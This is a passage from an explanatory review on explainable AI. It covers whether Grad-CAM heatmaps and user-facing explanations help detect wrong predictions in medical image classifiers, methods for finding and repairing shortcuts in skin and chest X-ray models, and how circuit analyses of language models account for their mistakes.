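| **Transformer, NIH** | 0.524 | 0.660 | 0.661 | 0.661 |
| **Transformer, Stanford** | 0.536 | 0.656 | 0.664 | 0.668 |
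| **Transformer, Hanoi** | 0.522 | 0.681 | 0.676 | 0.678 |

Enrichment was nearly useless for catching wrong predictions except with the convolutional network in Hanoi, where the margin still did better. Adding enrichment to the detector either made almost no difference or made the detector worse. The confidence intervals rule out an improvement of more than 0.011 in AUC for either model at any site.

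Confidence was a modest but useful guide to which flags were wrong. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the convolutional network's flags were wrong. Keeping only the half with the largest margins reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment reduced it to 50.3%. On the NIH images, choosing flags by enrichment was slightly worse than keeping them all.

The hypothesis about new hospitals had somewhat more support. The convolutional network's heatmaps became less concentrated for five of six findings at Stanford and four of ten in Hanoi. They did not become more concentrated for any finding. The transformer's heatmaps shifted in both directions. A hospital might therefore learn from a change in its heatmaps that its images differ from the training images, but not which predictions are wrong.

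The NIH results are less certain than the others because a program extracted the NIH labels from radiology reports. Some flags counted as wrong there may be real findings that the labels missed. But radiologists agreed on the labels at the other two sites, and enrichment did not help the detector there either. Chapagai and colleagues also tested only one way of summarising a heatmap, so another measure, such as disagreement between explanation methods, might work better.

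### A warning sign that changed direction

At the NIH, the detector learned to treat high enrichment in the convolutional network's heatmaps as a slight sign of error, because flags with more concentrated heatmaps were wrong a little more often than others with similar confidence. In Hanoi, flags with more concentrated heatmaps were more often right, so the rule learned at the NIH made the detector work worse with enrichment than without it.

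Chapagai and colleagues found the same pattern when they used LIME or SHAP heatmaps instead of Grad-CAM on smaller sets of images. The AUC of enrichment rose from 0.496 at the NIH to 0.600 in Hanoi with LIME, and from 0.454 to 0.556 with SHAP.

Much of the reversal probably comes from mixing different findings. The convolutional network's heatmaps are more concentrated for some findings than for others. At the NIH, the median enrichment was 1.94 for enlarged hearts and 1.44 for infiltration, a vague cloudiness in the lungs. Suppose that at one hospital most flags for enlarged hearts are right and most flags for infiltration are wrong. Right flags will then tend to have higher enrichment overall, even if enrichment and correctness are unrelated within each finding. At a hospital where the infiltration flags are more reliable, the relationship will reverse. The data fit this account, because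 within single findings the median AUC of enrichment was close to chance, at 0.51 at the NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi.

A hospital could avoid the wrong rule by refitting the detector on its own labelled cases. When Chapagai and colleagues tried this in Hanoi, the detector learned to treat high enrichment as a good sign, but its AUC rose by only 0.009, which could easily be chance.

Refitting was more useful for findings the models had missed. Heatmaps for missed findings tended to be more concentrated on the chest than those for truly absent findings, probably because the model had detected some evidence but not enough to report the finding. At Stanford, a refitted detector gained 0.030 in AUC for the convolutional network and 0.052 for the transformer.

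Even so, a hospital with labelled cases can probably do more good by using them to reset the thresholds. The convolutional network detected 42.4% of cases of pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lung tissue) at the NIH but only 0.8% at Stanford. It still ranked the Stanford patients well, with an AUC of 0.83, so the main problem was a threshold that didn't suit the Stanford images.

### Why a confident false alarm can have a plausible heatmap

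In some networks, the heatmap and the score are two arrangements of the same numbers. The convolutional network that Chapagai and colleagues used is one of these. Its last layers produce feature maps on a grid of *N* locations, average each map over the grid, and add up the averages using one weight per map. If *A*ₖ(*u*) is the value of feature map *k* at location *u*, *w*ₖ is that map's weight for the class, and *b* is a constant called the bias, the class score is

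*S* = *b* + Σₖ *w*ₖ × (1/*N*) Σᵤ *A*ₖ(*u*)

The class activation map uses the same weights but skips the averaging, so its value at location *u* is

*M*(*u*) = Σₖ *w*ₖ *A*ₖ(*u*)

Adding up the map over all locations gives

Σᵤ *M*(*u*) = Σₖ *w*ₖ Σᵤ *A*ₖ(*u*) = *N* × (*S* − *b*)

The map's total is therefore proportional to the score minus the bias. For example, if the map has values of 5, 1, 0 and 2 at four locations and the bias is −1, the total is 8 and the score is 8/4 − 1 = 1. Swapping the 5 and the 0 changes the heatmap but not the score.

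For this kind of network, Grad-CAM is the same map with its negative values set to zero and the rest divided by a constant. The heatmap and the score come from the same evidence, so a bright heatmap doesn't independently confirm a high score, though a doctor who sees both might think it does.

A confident false alarm has a high score, so its heatmap must contain large positive values somewhere. If the network misclassifies the shadow of a nipple as a nodule, the heatmap will show a bright spot on the chest, as it would for a real nodule. The heatmap is faithful, because the network did use that spot, and plausible, because nodules occur there, even though the prediction is wrong.

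Heatmaps could still reveal errors despite the identity, because the score depends on how much evidence there is, while enrichment depends on where it lies. Among flags, the two were almost uncorrelated. If most errors came from hospital tags outside the chest, enrichment would catch them. But fewer than 3% of the convolutional network's flags had an enrichment below 1, and wrong flags were about as concentrated on the chest as right ones. Most of the errors probably came from features on the chest, such as a nipple, rather than from tags. Enrichment did not help with the transformer either, which has no such identity, so the result doesn't depend on the identity.

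### Good heatmaps and good models

Even if heatmaps can't identify individual errors, they might still show whether a model will work on data from a new source. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) began with this expectation in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*. They trained networks with several methods that discourage using anything outside an expert-marked region, and checked whether networks with better-placed heatmaps performed better on new data.

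The first experiment used artificial images that contained one or two crosses. In the training images, a small box also appeared in one bottom corner if there was one cross and in the other if there were two. In the test images, the corners were swapped. An ordinary network learned to rely on the position of the box and got nearly every test image wrong, with an AUC of about 0. The methods that moved the heatmaps onto the crosses also improved performance, so here the heatmaps were a good guide to performance.

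Viviano and colleagues trained one network on images in which they had scrambled everything except the crosses, so it could not learn about the box. It classified the test images well, even though its heatmaps still marked the box. A developer who relied on the heatmaps would have rejected a sound network.

The researchers then used real medical images in which the disease was correlated with the hospital or the direction of the X-ray, and made that correlation different in training and testing. The training methods still improved performance, but the improvement was not strongly related to how well the heatmaps matched the experts' regions. Viviano and colleagues suggest that the cause of poor performance on new data may not always be in a particular part of the image. This is consistent with Zech and colleagues' finding that a network trained to recognise hospitals could use evidence from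 almost anywhere in an X-ray.

### Judging the AI and judging the image

People might notice things that a single number such as enrichment leaves out. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of heatmaps, 47 of which compared people who had heatmaps with people who did not. Of these, 26 found some benefit, 33 found no effect in at least one comparison, and 14 found some harm. The counts add up to more than 47 because one study can report different results for different conditions.

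The effect of heatmaps depended on the task. In studies where people judged the AI, for instance by predicting its output or deciding whether it relied on a shortcut, heatmaps tended to help when the AI was wrong. They helped only when the AI was right in studies where people judged the image itself, for instance by deciding whether it showed a disease.

If a heatmap marks a caption at the edge of a photograph, a developer learns that something is wrong with the model. If a heatmap marks a small fracture, a doctor may notice it when they would otherwise have missed it. But if it marks healthy bone, the doctor may start to see a fracture there. In one study that Müller describes, heatmaps led doctors to diagnose disease in normal images.

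A doctor's job is to judge the image, so heatmaps seem to help doctors least when the AI is wrong. This pattern is rough and has exceptions. Müller counted results without combining their sizes, and only 53% of the studies reported statistical tests. At least 62% tested lay people, while 9% tested experts in the subject of the images.

### People accept wrong predictions too

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) measured how often people believe wrong predictions that come with an explanation, using 19 online studies with 50 people each. In one study, participants saw a photograph of a bird beside a Grad-CAM heatmap, without a species name, and judged whether the model's prediction was correct. They accepted 72.4% of the right predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones.

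Converting these figures to AUC makes them comparable with Chapagai and colleagues' results. For a yes-or-no judgement, AUC is the average of the share of right predictions accepted and the share of wrong predictions rejected. Here that is (72.4% + 32.8%)/2, or about 0.53, in the same range as most of the results for enrichment.

If a model is right 80% of the time, a prediction whose heatmap someone finds convincing has only an 81% chance of being right. Someone who rejected every prediction with an unconvincing heatmap would discard more than three right predictions for each wrong one.

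In another task, participants saw four possible predictions for the same bird, each with its own heatmap, and chose the one they thought was correct. They chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the model was right and 26.4% of the time when it was wrong, close to the 25% expected from guessing. When Kim and colleagues instead asked which class the model had predicted, participants answered correctly 53.6% of the time when the model was wrong. The heatmaps gave people some help in identifying the model's prediction but almost no help in judging whether it was correct.

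Networks designed to be readable did only a little better. One compares parts of the bird with prototypes, the approach that Rudin recommends for images. People accepted 73.2% of its right predictions and 53.6% of its wrong ones, for an AUC of about 0.60. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that the study did not show people the network's actual comparison, because the display separated the prototypes by class and hid how strongly each one matched. Kim and colleagues had simplified the display after trial runs, since a full explanation contains ten prototypes with their sources, scores and weights. The objection is fair, but a busy doctor might also need a simplified version.

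The study shows that these explanations were not enough for people to tell right predictions from wrong ones. It can't show that heatmaps made people more trusting, because it had no group without explanations. Without species names or heatmaps, participants in such a group would have had nothing to base a judgement on.

### Predicting a model's mistakes

A person who understands a model should be able to predict when it will fail. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in 14 new pictures. For each picture, participants could study 12 similar examples: six that the network had classified correctly, three in which it had missed the animal, and three in which it had reported an animal that was not there. Half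 of the participants also saw heatmaps of the examples.

Participants with heatmaps predicted the network's output correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those without, a barely statistically significant difference (p = 0.045). All groups did much better on the network's successes than on its failures. They were right for 79.4% of the animals it detected, 46.9% of its false alarms and 36.7% of the animals it missed. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that they did not design the study to compare these types of picture, so the differences are only suggestive. Participants expected the network to be right about two-thirds of the time, but it was right on only six of the 14 pictures.

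The heatmaps also showed little when the network missed an animal, because a heatmap marks evidence for an answer and the network may have found hardly any. The cause might be poor lighting or low contrast, which has no particular location for a heatmap to mark. Participants with heatmaps talked more about legs, tails and outlines, and less about the background and colour, so the heatmaps may have drawn their attention away from some causes of failure.

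Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, made the task easier by telling people that the model had made a mistake. They showed online workers a picture with its correct label and asked them to pick the model's wrong answer from five options. In their better-controlled experiment, two separate groups saw the same 200 pictures. Workers with heatmaps chose correctly 63% of the time, compared with 73% for workers without them. In an earlier experiment with different pictures, the figures were 73% with heatmaps and 81% without.

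| Probable cause of the error | With heatmaps | Without heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| The model used only part of the object | 57% | 52% |
| The model named another object in the picture | 74% | 71% |
| Two kinds of object look alike | 66% | 84% |
| The model relied on the background or setting | 41% | 59% |

Only the last two differences were statistically significant. Without a heatmap, people could often succeed by choosing whichever option looked most like the object, since the other four options were random. The heatmaps may have distracted the people who saw them from this strategy. Shen and Huang also showed five heatmaps at once, from three methods, which may have confused people more than one good heatmap would have.

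The result for backgrounds is surprising because heatmaps are supposed to be good at revealing this kind of error. Colin, Fel and colleagues found in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* that heatmaps can be good at this if people see several examples of the same rule. In their tests, 1,150 people studied a network's outputs and then predicted its answers for new pictures without heatmaps. One network told wolves from huskies by their backgrounds, another told two families of leaves apart, and a third often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The table gives the share of correct predictions after the last of three training sessions.

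| Task | No heatmaps in training | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wolves and huskies** | 62.9% | 84.1% | 78.0% |
| **Leaves** | 78.6% | 82.4% | 86.3% |
| **Foxes** | 58.8% | 54.1% | 61.4% |

Heatmaps clearly helped with the wolves and helped somewhat with the leaves. For the foxes, which Colin and colleagues chose in order to study the network's failures, none of the six methods they tested was significantly better than no heatmap.

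Like Rudin, they point out that a heatmap shows where the evidence is but not how the network used it. People can easily tell snow from grass, but if a heatmap marks a fox's ears, they still don't know whether the network responded to the ears' shape, size or colour. Heatmaps were less useful when the marked regions of the two classes looked more alike. Faithfulness scores from the deletion test did not predict how useful a method would be, so a more faithful heatmap might not have helped with the foxes.

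### Clinicians and a biased model

Most of these studies tested lay people on animals and everyday objects. The best evidence on clinicians comes from a randomised study by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers assigned 226 to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone.

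Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that a standard model with explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points compared with no AI. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and explanations did not reverse the drop. The 4.4-point gain includes the benefit of the predictions themselves, so it does not measure what the explanations added.

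The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* notes that the biased model's explanations openly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians could have seen from this that the model was relying on the wrong evidence, but the explanations still didn't help them. Some may not have recognised what the heatmap marked, or may have thought the diagnosis could still be right. The patients were written cases in a survey, so clinicians might be more careful, or more rushed, in a real hospital.

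This result resembles Adebayo and colleagues' study of planted shortcuts, in which people who did not know what to look for failed to clearly reject a faulty model.

Explanations also added little in a study of 35 neurosurgeons, which the 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* counts among the few with a low risk of bias. The neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans first on their own (82.5% accuracy), then with an AI prediction (87.7%), and then with a prediction and a SmoothGrad heatmap (88.5%). The last increase was not statistically significant and might have come from practice, since the heatmaps came last. These averages don't show whether heatmaps helped on the scans that the AI got wrong.

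The same review describes an experiment with 118 people who were not medical experts. Participants rated counterfactual explanations, the kind in the loan example, above LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation for understanding, trust and satisfaction. Counterfactuals might supply some of the "what" that heatmaps lack. But the ratings don't show whether counterfactuals help people catch errors, because a person can be satisfied with an explanation and still accept a wrong answer.

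Some user studies can't show whether explanations help people catch wrong predictions, because they include no wrong predictions. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only cases in which the diagnostic advice was correct, and acknowledges this as a limitation. *Explaining graph convolutional network predictions for clinicians* asked experts to judge explanations for five patients, all of whom the model had classified correctly. The experts still rejected the model's prediction in 15% of their answers, but this doesn't show how often they would have accepted a wrong one. Selecting only correct cases is as misleading in a user study as in a figure, because an explanation that makes people agree with every prediction would score very well.

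### Before and after the answer is known

Heatmaps can help people explain an error without helping them recognise one. Suppose a model labels a husky in snow as a wolf, and the heatmap marks the snow. A developer who knows the animal is a husky then has a good explanation of the mistake. But the heatmap would also mark the snow in a picture of a wolf that the model labels correctly. In both cases it reveals that the model relies on snow, but it doesn't show which label is wrong.

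The same is true of the invented model that detects only chest drains, which was right about 80 of the 100 patients it flagged. A perfectly faithful heatmap would mark the drain every time. A doctor who saw it would be right to distrust the model's reasoning, but if the doctor concluded that the patient's lung was healthy, that would be wrong four times out of five. The doctor would have to check for a collapsed lung without relying on the model.

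In Shen and Huang's study, workers knew the correct label and knew that the model was wrong, but heatmaps still made them worse at guessing which label it had predicted. Heatmaps are most useful when an error has a visible cause, such as snow, that people can tell apart from the real evidence, and when people can compare several cases. They are much less useful when the prediction is based on the right part of the image but is still wrong.

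Developers can compare explanations of right and wrong predictions because they have labelled test data. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* recommends that they compare the features that contributed most to true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. It cautions that the main features may overlap between right and wrong predictions. If the features differ, developers could use the difference to create a warning for new patients, for example by asking a doctor to double-check every case the model flags because of a drain. They would then have to test whether the warning catches errors that the model's confidence does not reveal. They would also have to repeat the test at each hospital, because a warning that works at one may mislead doctors at another.

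## Does explaining errors lead to better models?

Once developers know which predictions were wrong, they can look for the cause of each error and try to fix the model. Researchers have designed several explanation methods for this purpose, but they have tested the explanations themselves more often than whether the model improved afterwards.

### Why the wrong class and not the right one

A picture's heatmaps for the right and wrong classes can look almost the same, as in Rudin's husky example, so they may not explain why the model predicted one class rather than the other.

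Contrastive explanation asks why the model chose the wrong class over the correct one. Vermeire and Martens (2020), in *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual*, developed a method that looks for parts of the picture whose removal lets the correct class win:

1. A program divides the misclassified picture into segments of similar pixels.
2. It removes each segment in turn, for example by filling it with the picture's average colour, and records the model's scores.
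3. It keeps the removal that most favours the correct class over the wrong one, then tries removing a further segment as well.
4. It stops when the model gives the correct answer. The removed segments are the explanation.

When a model mistook a revolver for a pencil sharpener, the method picked out the revolver's cylinder. When it mistook a beacon for a missile, the method picked out clouds that looked like a missile's exhaust.

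Vermeire and Martens ran the method on 2,121 misclassified pictures, and it found an explanation for 86% of them within 15 seconds each. A high rate is unsurprising, because the method keeps removing segments until the model's answer changes. A picture with several blank patches is unlike the model's training data, so the answer may change for reasons unrelated to the original error. Vermeire and Martens suggest that developers use the explanations to decide what extra training data to collect, but they did not retrain a model to see whether this works.

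Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025), in *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability*, avoid blank patches by working inside the network. Their program replaces the most influential features of the misclassified picture with similar features from correctly classified pictures until the network gives the right answer. In one example, where a model had mistaken a cactus wren for a roadrunner, the bird's head supported the wrong answer and the area around its feet supported the right one. On bird pictures, the method scored 10.27 on the deletion test, compared with 18.61 for Grad-CAM (lower is better). Zhang and colleagues did not use the explanations to improve a classifier either.

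### Finding the filters responsible

Levin, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Where do Models go Wrong?*, look for the cause of an error among the network's parameters instead of the pixels. Their method, parameter-space saliency, starts with the loss on a misclassified image and measures how sensitive it is to each parameter. For a filter *k* with *n* parameters *θ*ᵢ, the average sensitivity is

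*s*ₖ = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |∂loss/∂*θ*ᵢ|

Filters in early layers have high values for almost every image. To find the filters that are unusually sensitive for this one, the method subtracts the filter's average over many images, *μ*ₖ, and divides by its standard deviation, *σ*ₖ:

saliency of filter *k* = (*s*ₖ − *μ*ₖ) / *σ*ₖ

Levin and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each misclassified image, they switched off the most salient filters. Switching off about 30 worked best, correcting 12% of the errors. Switching off random filters corrected fewer, so the method finds filters that matter.

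Levin and colleagues also adjusted the network slightly, using a single misclassified image each time. Changing only the 150 most salient filters, about 0.6% of the total, corrected as many of these images as changing the whole network. It also corrected other errors with similar saliency patterns more often than changing random filters did. But they looked only at images the network already got wrong, so this test couldn't show whether the adjustment caused new errors. They present the adjustment as a check on the explanation, not as a method of repair.

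A further step marks the pixels that most affect the salient filters. In a photograph of a great white shark that the network misclassified as a killer whale, these pixels were on a seal and a boat. Covering the seal alone did not correct the classification, but covering both marked areas did. Pasting the seal and boat into 40 other shark photographs raised the killer whale score in 39 of them, by 3.75% on average.

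Levin and colleagues also show several images that the network misclassified at first but classified correctly after the researchers masked the most salient 5% of pixels. They chose these examples from cases where masking had raised confidence in the correct class by at least 25%, and they note that in other cases masking lowered it. The examples are therefore selected successes, even though they all begin with a wrong prediction. In a broader and more informative test, the researchers masked salient pixels outside the main object. Confidence in the correct class rose on average, while masking random pixels there had no significant effect.

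### Grouping errors and describing them

A developer can rarely repair a model one picture at a time, so other methods look for groups of images on which it does badly. DOMINO, a method from 2022, places images in the internal space of a model trained on pictures and text, clusters the difficult ones, and then searches for words that fit each cluster. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2023), in *PRIME*, reverse the order and start with the words:

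1. A tagging model lists what it recognises in each picture, such as "black", "branch" or "hang".
2. A program discards rare tags and tries every combination of up to four of the others within each class.
3. It keeps a combination if enough pictures have all the tags (at least 30 in one experiment) and the classifier's accuracy on them is well below its average for the class (by at least 30 percentage points).
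4. It rejects combinations with unnecessary tags. Removing either tag from a pair, for example, must raise accuracy by at least 10 points.

One classifier was 86% accurate on apes overall. On new pictures, its accuracy was 69% to 73% for apes with any one of the three tags above, about 55% with two, and 41% with all three. A developer could respond by collecting more pictures of black apes hanging from branches.

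DOMINO's descriptions were often less useful. For foxes, they included "a photo of the titanic sinking" and "a photo of oil shale". Rezaei and colleagues argue that clusters in a model's internal space don't always match features that people can name. In a set of celebrity photographs, two pictures that shared at least five labelled attributes were farther apart in that space than a random pair 34% of the time.

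PRIME's descriptions also matched their pictures better on automatic measures. However, these measures do not show which method found more of the classifier's errors. PRIME can describe only what its tagging model recognises, so a hospital would need one trained on medical images. The descriptions also do not establish why the classifier fails. It may fail on these apes because of the branches, the poses or the poor light in a forest. Rezaei and colleagues suggest generating extra training pictures from the descriptions, but they used generated pictures only to confirm that the classifier failed on them.

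### Coloured patches on skin photographs

Skin cancer classifiers provide an example of a flaw that was discovered and then repaired. The ISIC archive is a public collection of skin photographs, many of which show a coloured patch beside the lesion that doctors use to calibrate colours. In one widely used selection, patches appear in 8,973 of 19,298 pictures of benign lesions and in none of the 2,506 pictures of cancers. Earlier researchers had covered parts of the images and found that classifiers relied on the patches.

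Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, measured how much a skin cancer classifier relied on patches in the pictures. They removed patches from pictures of benign lesions by inpainting, in which a second network fills part of a picture with realistic skin. They also pasted patches into 361 pictures of cancers, leaving out pictures where the patch covered the lesion. They then inpainted the patches out of the training pictures and trained a new classifier.

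| Correct answers on | Original classifier | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| **All cancers** | 90.2% | 86.8% |
| **All benign lesions** | 75.0% | 77.5% |
| **Benign lesions with a patch** | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| **The same lesions, patch removed** | 78.8% | 99.3% |
| **Cancers in the insertion test, no patch** | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| **The same cancers, patch inserted** | 19.1% | 51.2% |

The original classifier missed about four in five cancers when a patch was present. The ordinary test contained no cancers with patches, so it could not detect this failure.

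The ordinary errors were a misleading clue to how much the original classifier relied on patches. It raised false alarms for 46.3% of benign lesions without a patch and only 0.1% of those with one, which suggests an enormous reliance. But the retrained classifier, which hardly needed the patches to recognise benign lesions, had nearly as large a gap, at 41.4% and 0.1%. The lesions photographed with patches were probably easier to classify to begin with. Altering the pictures measured the shortcut much better than comparing error rates did.

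The repair worked only partly, as inserting a patch still made the retrained classifier miss many more cancers. To check whether the patches had covered useful skin, Nauta and colleagues inpainted the same areas instead, which did not cause a similar rise in missed cancers. They suggest that the classifier made these errors because its training images contained no patches. Pasting patches into training images of both cancers and benign lesions might work better, since the classifier would then learn that patches don't distinguish the two.

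The retrained classifier also missed 34 more of every 1,000 cancers on the ordinary test, but raised 25 fewer false alarms per 1,000 benign lesions. Both classifiers used the same threshold, so lowering it for the retrained classifier might catch some of the missed cancers while raising more false alarms.

Another shortcut may have replaced the first. In the new training data, only benign pictures contained inpainted skin, so a classifier could learn to treat inpainting as a sign of a benign lesion. Nauta and colleagues raised this possibility but found little evidence for it, though their figures leave some doubt. Inpainting random areas of pictures without patches reduced the share of cancers detected from 90.2% to 87.0% for the original classifier, and from 86.8% to 79.3% for the retrained one. We would expect this larger drop if the retrained classifier had begun to use the inpainting.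 In a few pictures, inpainting over ruler marks also lowered the predicted probability of cancer. Ruler marks are more common beside cancers, so they could be another shortcut.

### Training a model to look at the lungs

Developers can also put the explanation into the training itself. Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification*, trained models to keep their heatmaps inside the lungs. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the classifier's heatmaps from outlines of the lungs. The classifier then learns to fool the discriminator while still making correct diagnoses, by minimising

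classification loss + 0.5 × heatmap loss

where the heatmap loss is high if the discriminator can tell that the heatmap isn't a lung outline. After training, the developers discard the discriminator, so the finished classifier runs as fast as before.

With one common network design, the share of the heatmap outside the lungs fell from 32.5% to 27.0%. The F1 score, which combines the share of cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right, rose from 0.898 to 0.926. The model found more of the COVID-19 cases (93.4%, up from 85.0%) but fewer of the lung opacity cases (89.8%, down from 92.6%). In some of the remaining errors, the heatmap covered too little of the lung.

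The better heatmaps are weak evidence that the model reasons better, because it was trained to produce them. Each point in a late layer of such a network depends on a large area of the X-ray, so information from a tag outside the lungs can still affect a point inside them. The method also sets negative values in the heatmap to zero, which hides any evidence against a diagnosis. Covering or changing the area outside the lungs would be a more direct test. Batchuluun and colleagues instead checked whether predictions changed when they rotated the X-rays slightly.

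The rise in F1 is better evidence, but the test may have been too easy. The researchers balanced the classes by adding altered copies of some X-rays before they divided the images into training and test sets, so copies of the same X-ray may have been in both. They also did not test the model on a separate collection of images, where reliance on the background would be most likely to cause errors. Even a model that uses only the lungs can rely on a spurious feature in that region, such as a chest drain.

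In August, *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* (Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reported a simpler method without a discriminator. It penalises the classifier only if more of the heatmap lies outside the lungs than inside. It also blurs, shuffles or dims the lungs and penalises the classifier if one of these changes affects the output much more than the others. F1 rose from 0.899 to 0.931 on the same collection. However, the printed counts of right and wrong answers for COVID-19 and lung opacity are identical to those in the June paper, despite the different training method. Until someone explains this, the second result should not count as independent confirmation of the first.

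Viviano and colleagues' experiments give another reason for caution, since the benefit of similar training had little to do with how well the heatmaps matched the regions experts had marked.

### Whether the repair needed the explanation

Nauta and colleagues needed the locations of the patches but not a heatmap. Just Train Twice, a method from 2021, needs even less. It trains a model, gives extra weight to the training examples the model got wrong, and trains again. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) lists it among the methods that don't require shortcut labels. The same paper warns that randomly altering the training images, another general remedy, can hide small details that doctors need for a diagnosis.

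If developers do have labels for the shortcut, they may not need to retrain the whole model. A shortcut such as a chest drain divides patients into groups with very different rates of disease. The methods in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* adjust the model's predictions as if these rates were equal, without changing the part of the network that processes the image. In the paper's tests on drains and collapsed lungs, they outperformed all the other repair methods by large margins.

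A simple version of the idea uses odds, the probability that a patient is ill divided by the probability that the patient is not:

adjusted odds = model's odds × overall odds / odds in the patient's group

In the invented hospital with 1,000 X-rays, 80 of the 100 patients with a drain had a collapsed lung, compared with 20 of the 900 without. Suppose a model gives a patient without a drain a 20% probability of a collapsed lung. The adjusted odds are 0.25 × (100/900) / (20/880), or about 1.22, which is a probability of 55%. The adjustment raises the probability because 20% is well above the 2.2% rate among patients without a drain. For a patient with a drain, a prediction of 80% falls to 10%, the overall rate, because it matches the rate among patients with a drain and so reflects no evidence beyond the drain itself.

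A successful repair can therefore make a model look worse on the usual test data. The model that detects only drains was 96% accurate, but after this adjustment it would give everyone the same probability. The loss of accuracy would show that the model had never learned to recognise a collapsed lung.

These repairs still depend on someone finding or labelling the shortcut, and explanations may help with that. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) describes a process in which programs look for unusual explanations or concepts inside a model, experts decide which are spurious, and the programs then help label the affected images. Clustering heatmaps can also reveal shortcuts, as it did with the borders on aeroplane pictures. *RoentMod* uses edited X-rays both to find shortcuts and to correct them.

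Researchers could measure how much explanations add by giving one group of developers a model's errors and another group the same errors with explanations, letting both repair the model, and comparing the results at a new hospital. Neither the skin study nor the lung studies included this comparison.

### Errors with no general lesson

Some apparent errors are mistakes in the labels. Vermeire and Martens examined the main cases where their method failed and found many pictures with more than one reasonable label. For a photograph of a computer mouse on a desk, for example, the label might be "mouse" and the model's answer "desk". Levin and colleagues also show a case where the network's answer was better than the label.

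Even a small share of wrong labels can matter. Suppose a model gives the right yes-or-no answer for 96% of 1,000 images, and 2% of the labels are wrong, independently of the model's mistakes. About 39 of its apparent errors will be real, and about 19 will be right answers with wrong labels. A developer who tried to explain all 58 would spend about a third of the effort looking for faults that don't exist. Just Train Twice could do more harm, because it would give extra weight to wrongly labelled training examples.

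Other errors are real but isolated. PRIME can form about four million combinations of up to four tags from a set of 100, so a few groups may look difficult only by chance. To test for this, Rezaei and colleagues checked their groups on new pictures. PRIME had found 132 groups in one collection, and for 86% of them the classifier's accuracy on new pictures was still at least 25 percentage points below normal. Developers can run the same check before they change a model, and ignore any group that is no longer difficult.

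## Do mechanisms found on correct answers explain a language model's mistakes?

Developers who want to correct a language model's mistakes need to know what inside the model causes them. Researchers have traced many circuits in language models, but often only on prompts that the model answers correctly. A circuit found this way may explain how a model subtracts correctly without explaining why it sometimes makes mistakes.

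### Why researchers discard wrong answers

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for the circuits that four language models use for problems such as "226 − 68 =". They used only "prompts that are correctly completed by the model", to reduce noise and to find only the parts responsible for correct answers. They cite two earlier studies that did the same, including the one that found the 26-head circuit for continuing "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The study that kept only couplets that rhymed followed a similar rule.

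Studying only problems that the model answers correctly suits the method Nikankin and colleagues used. To find out which parts of the model mattered, they replaced one part's activity with its activity on a different problem. They counted the part as important if this made the correct answer less likely and the other problem's answer more likely. On a problem that the model gets wrong, the same test would mix parts that help with parts that mislead.

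The filter therefore supports claims about how a model reaches correct answers, but not about how it does arithmetic in general. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) warns that results from this method apply only to the kinds of prompts that researchers tested. It also describes how a circuit can seem to recover all of a model's performance, or even more, if it contains half of the parts that favour the correct answer and none of those that oppose it. When the model makes a mistake, the opposing parts are an obvious place to look for the cause.

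### A circuit that is right when the model is wrong

Suppose a model is tested on all 100 sums of a number in the twenties and a number in the thirties, such as 24 + 36. One part of the model always computes the correct answer. A second, faulty part becomes active only when the last digits add up to exactly 10, and it makes the model leave out the carried 1, so the model answers 50 instead of 60. This happens in nine sums, from 21 + 39 to 29 + 31, so the model is right 91% of the time.

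If a researcher keeps only the 91 sums the model gets right, switching off the faulty part changes none of the answers, so the researcher leaves it out of the circuit. The remaining circuit reproduces all 91 answers but none of the model's nine mistakes, because it answers those sums correctly. If the researcher then puts the nine sums back and reports a single figure, the circuit agrees with the model 91% of the time, and only separate figures for right and wrong answers would show that it misses every mistake.

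### How many mistakes real circuits reproduce

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) reported such separate figures for real circuits in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*. On prompts like the one about Mary and John, they counted whichever of the two names GPT-2 small scored higher as its answer. The model chose the wrong name in 884 of 100,000 prompts. They then ran four circuits for this task, replacing the activity of everything outside each circuit with averages, and checked whether the circuit chose the same name as the full model.

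| Circuit | How researchers find it | Right answers reproduced | Mistakes reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| **26 heads** | By hand | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| **ACDC** | A program removes connections that barely affect the output | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| **EAP-IG** | A program estimates each connection's effect from gradients | 99.1% | 41.7% |
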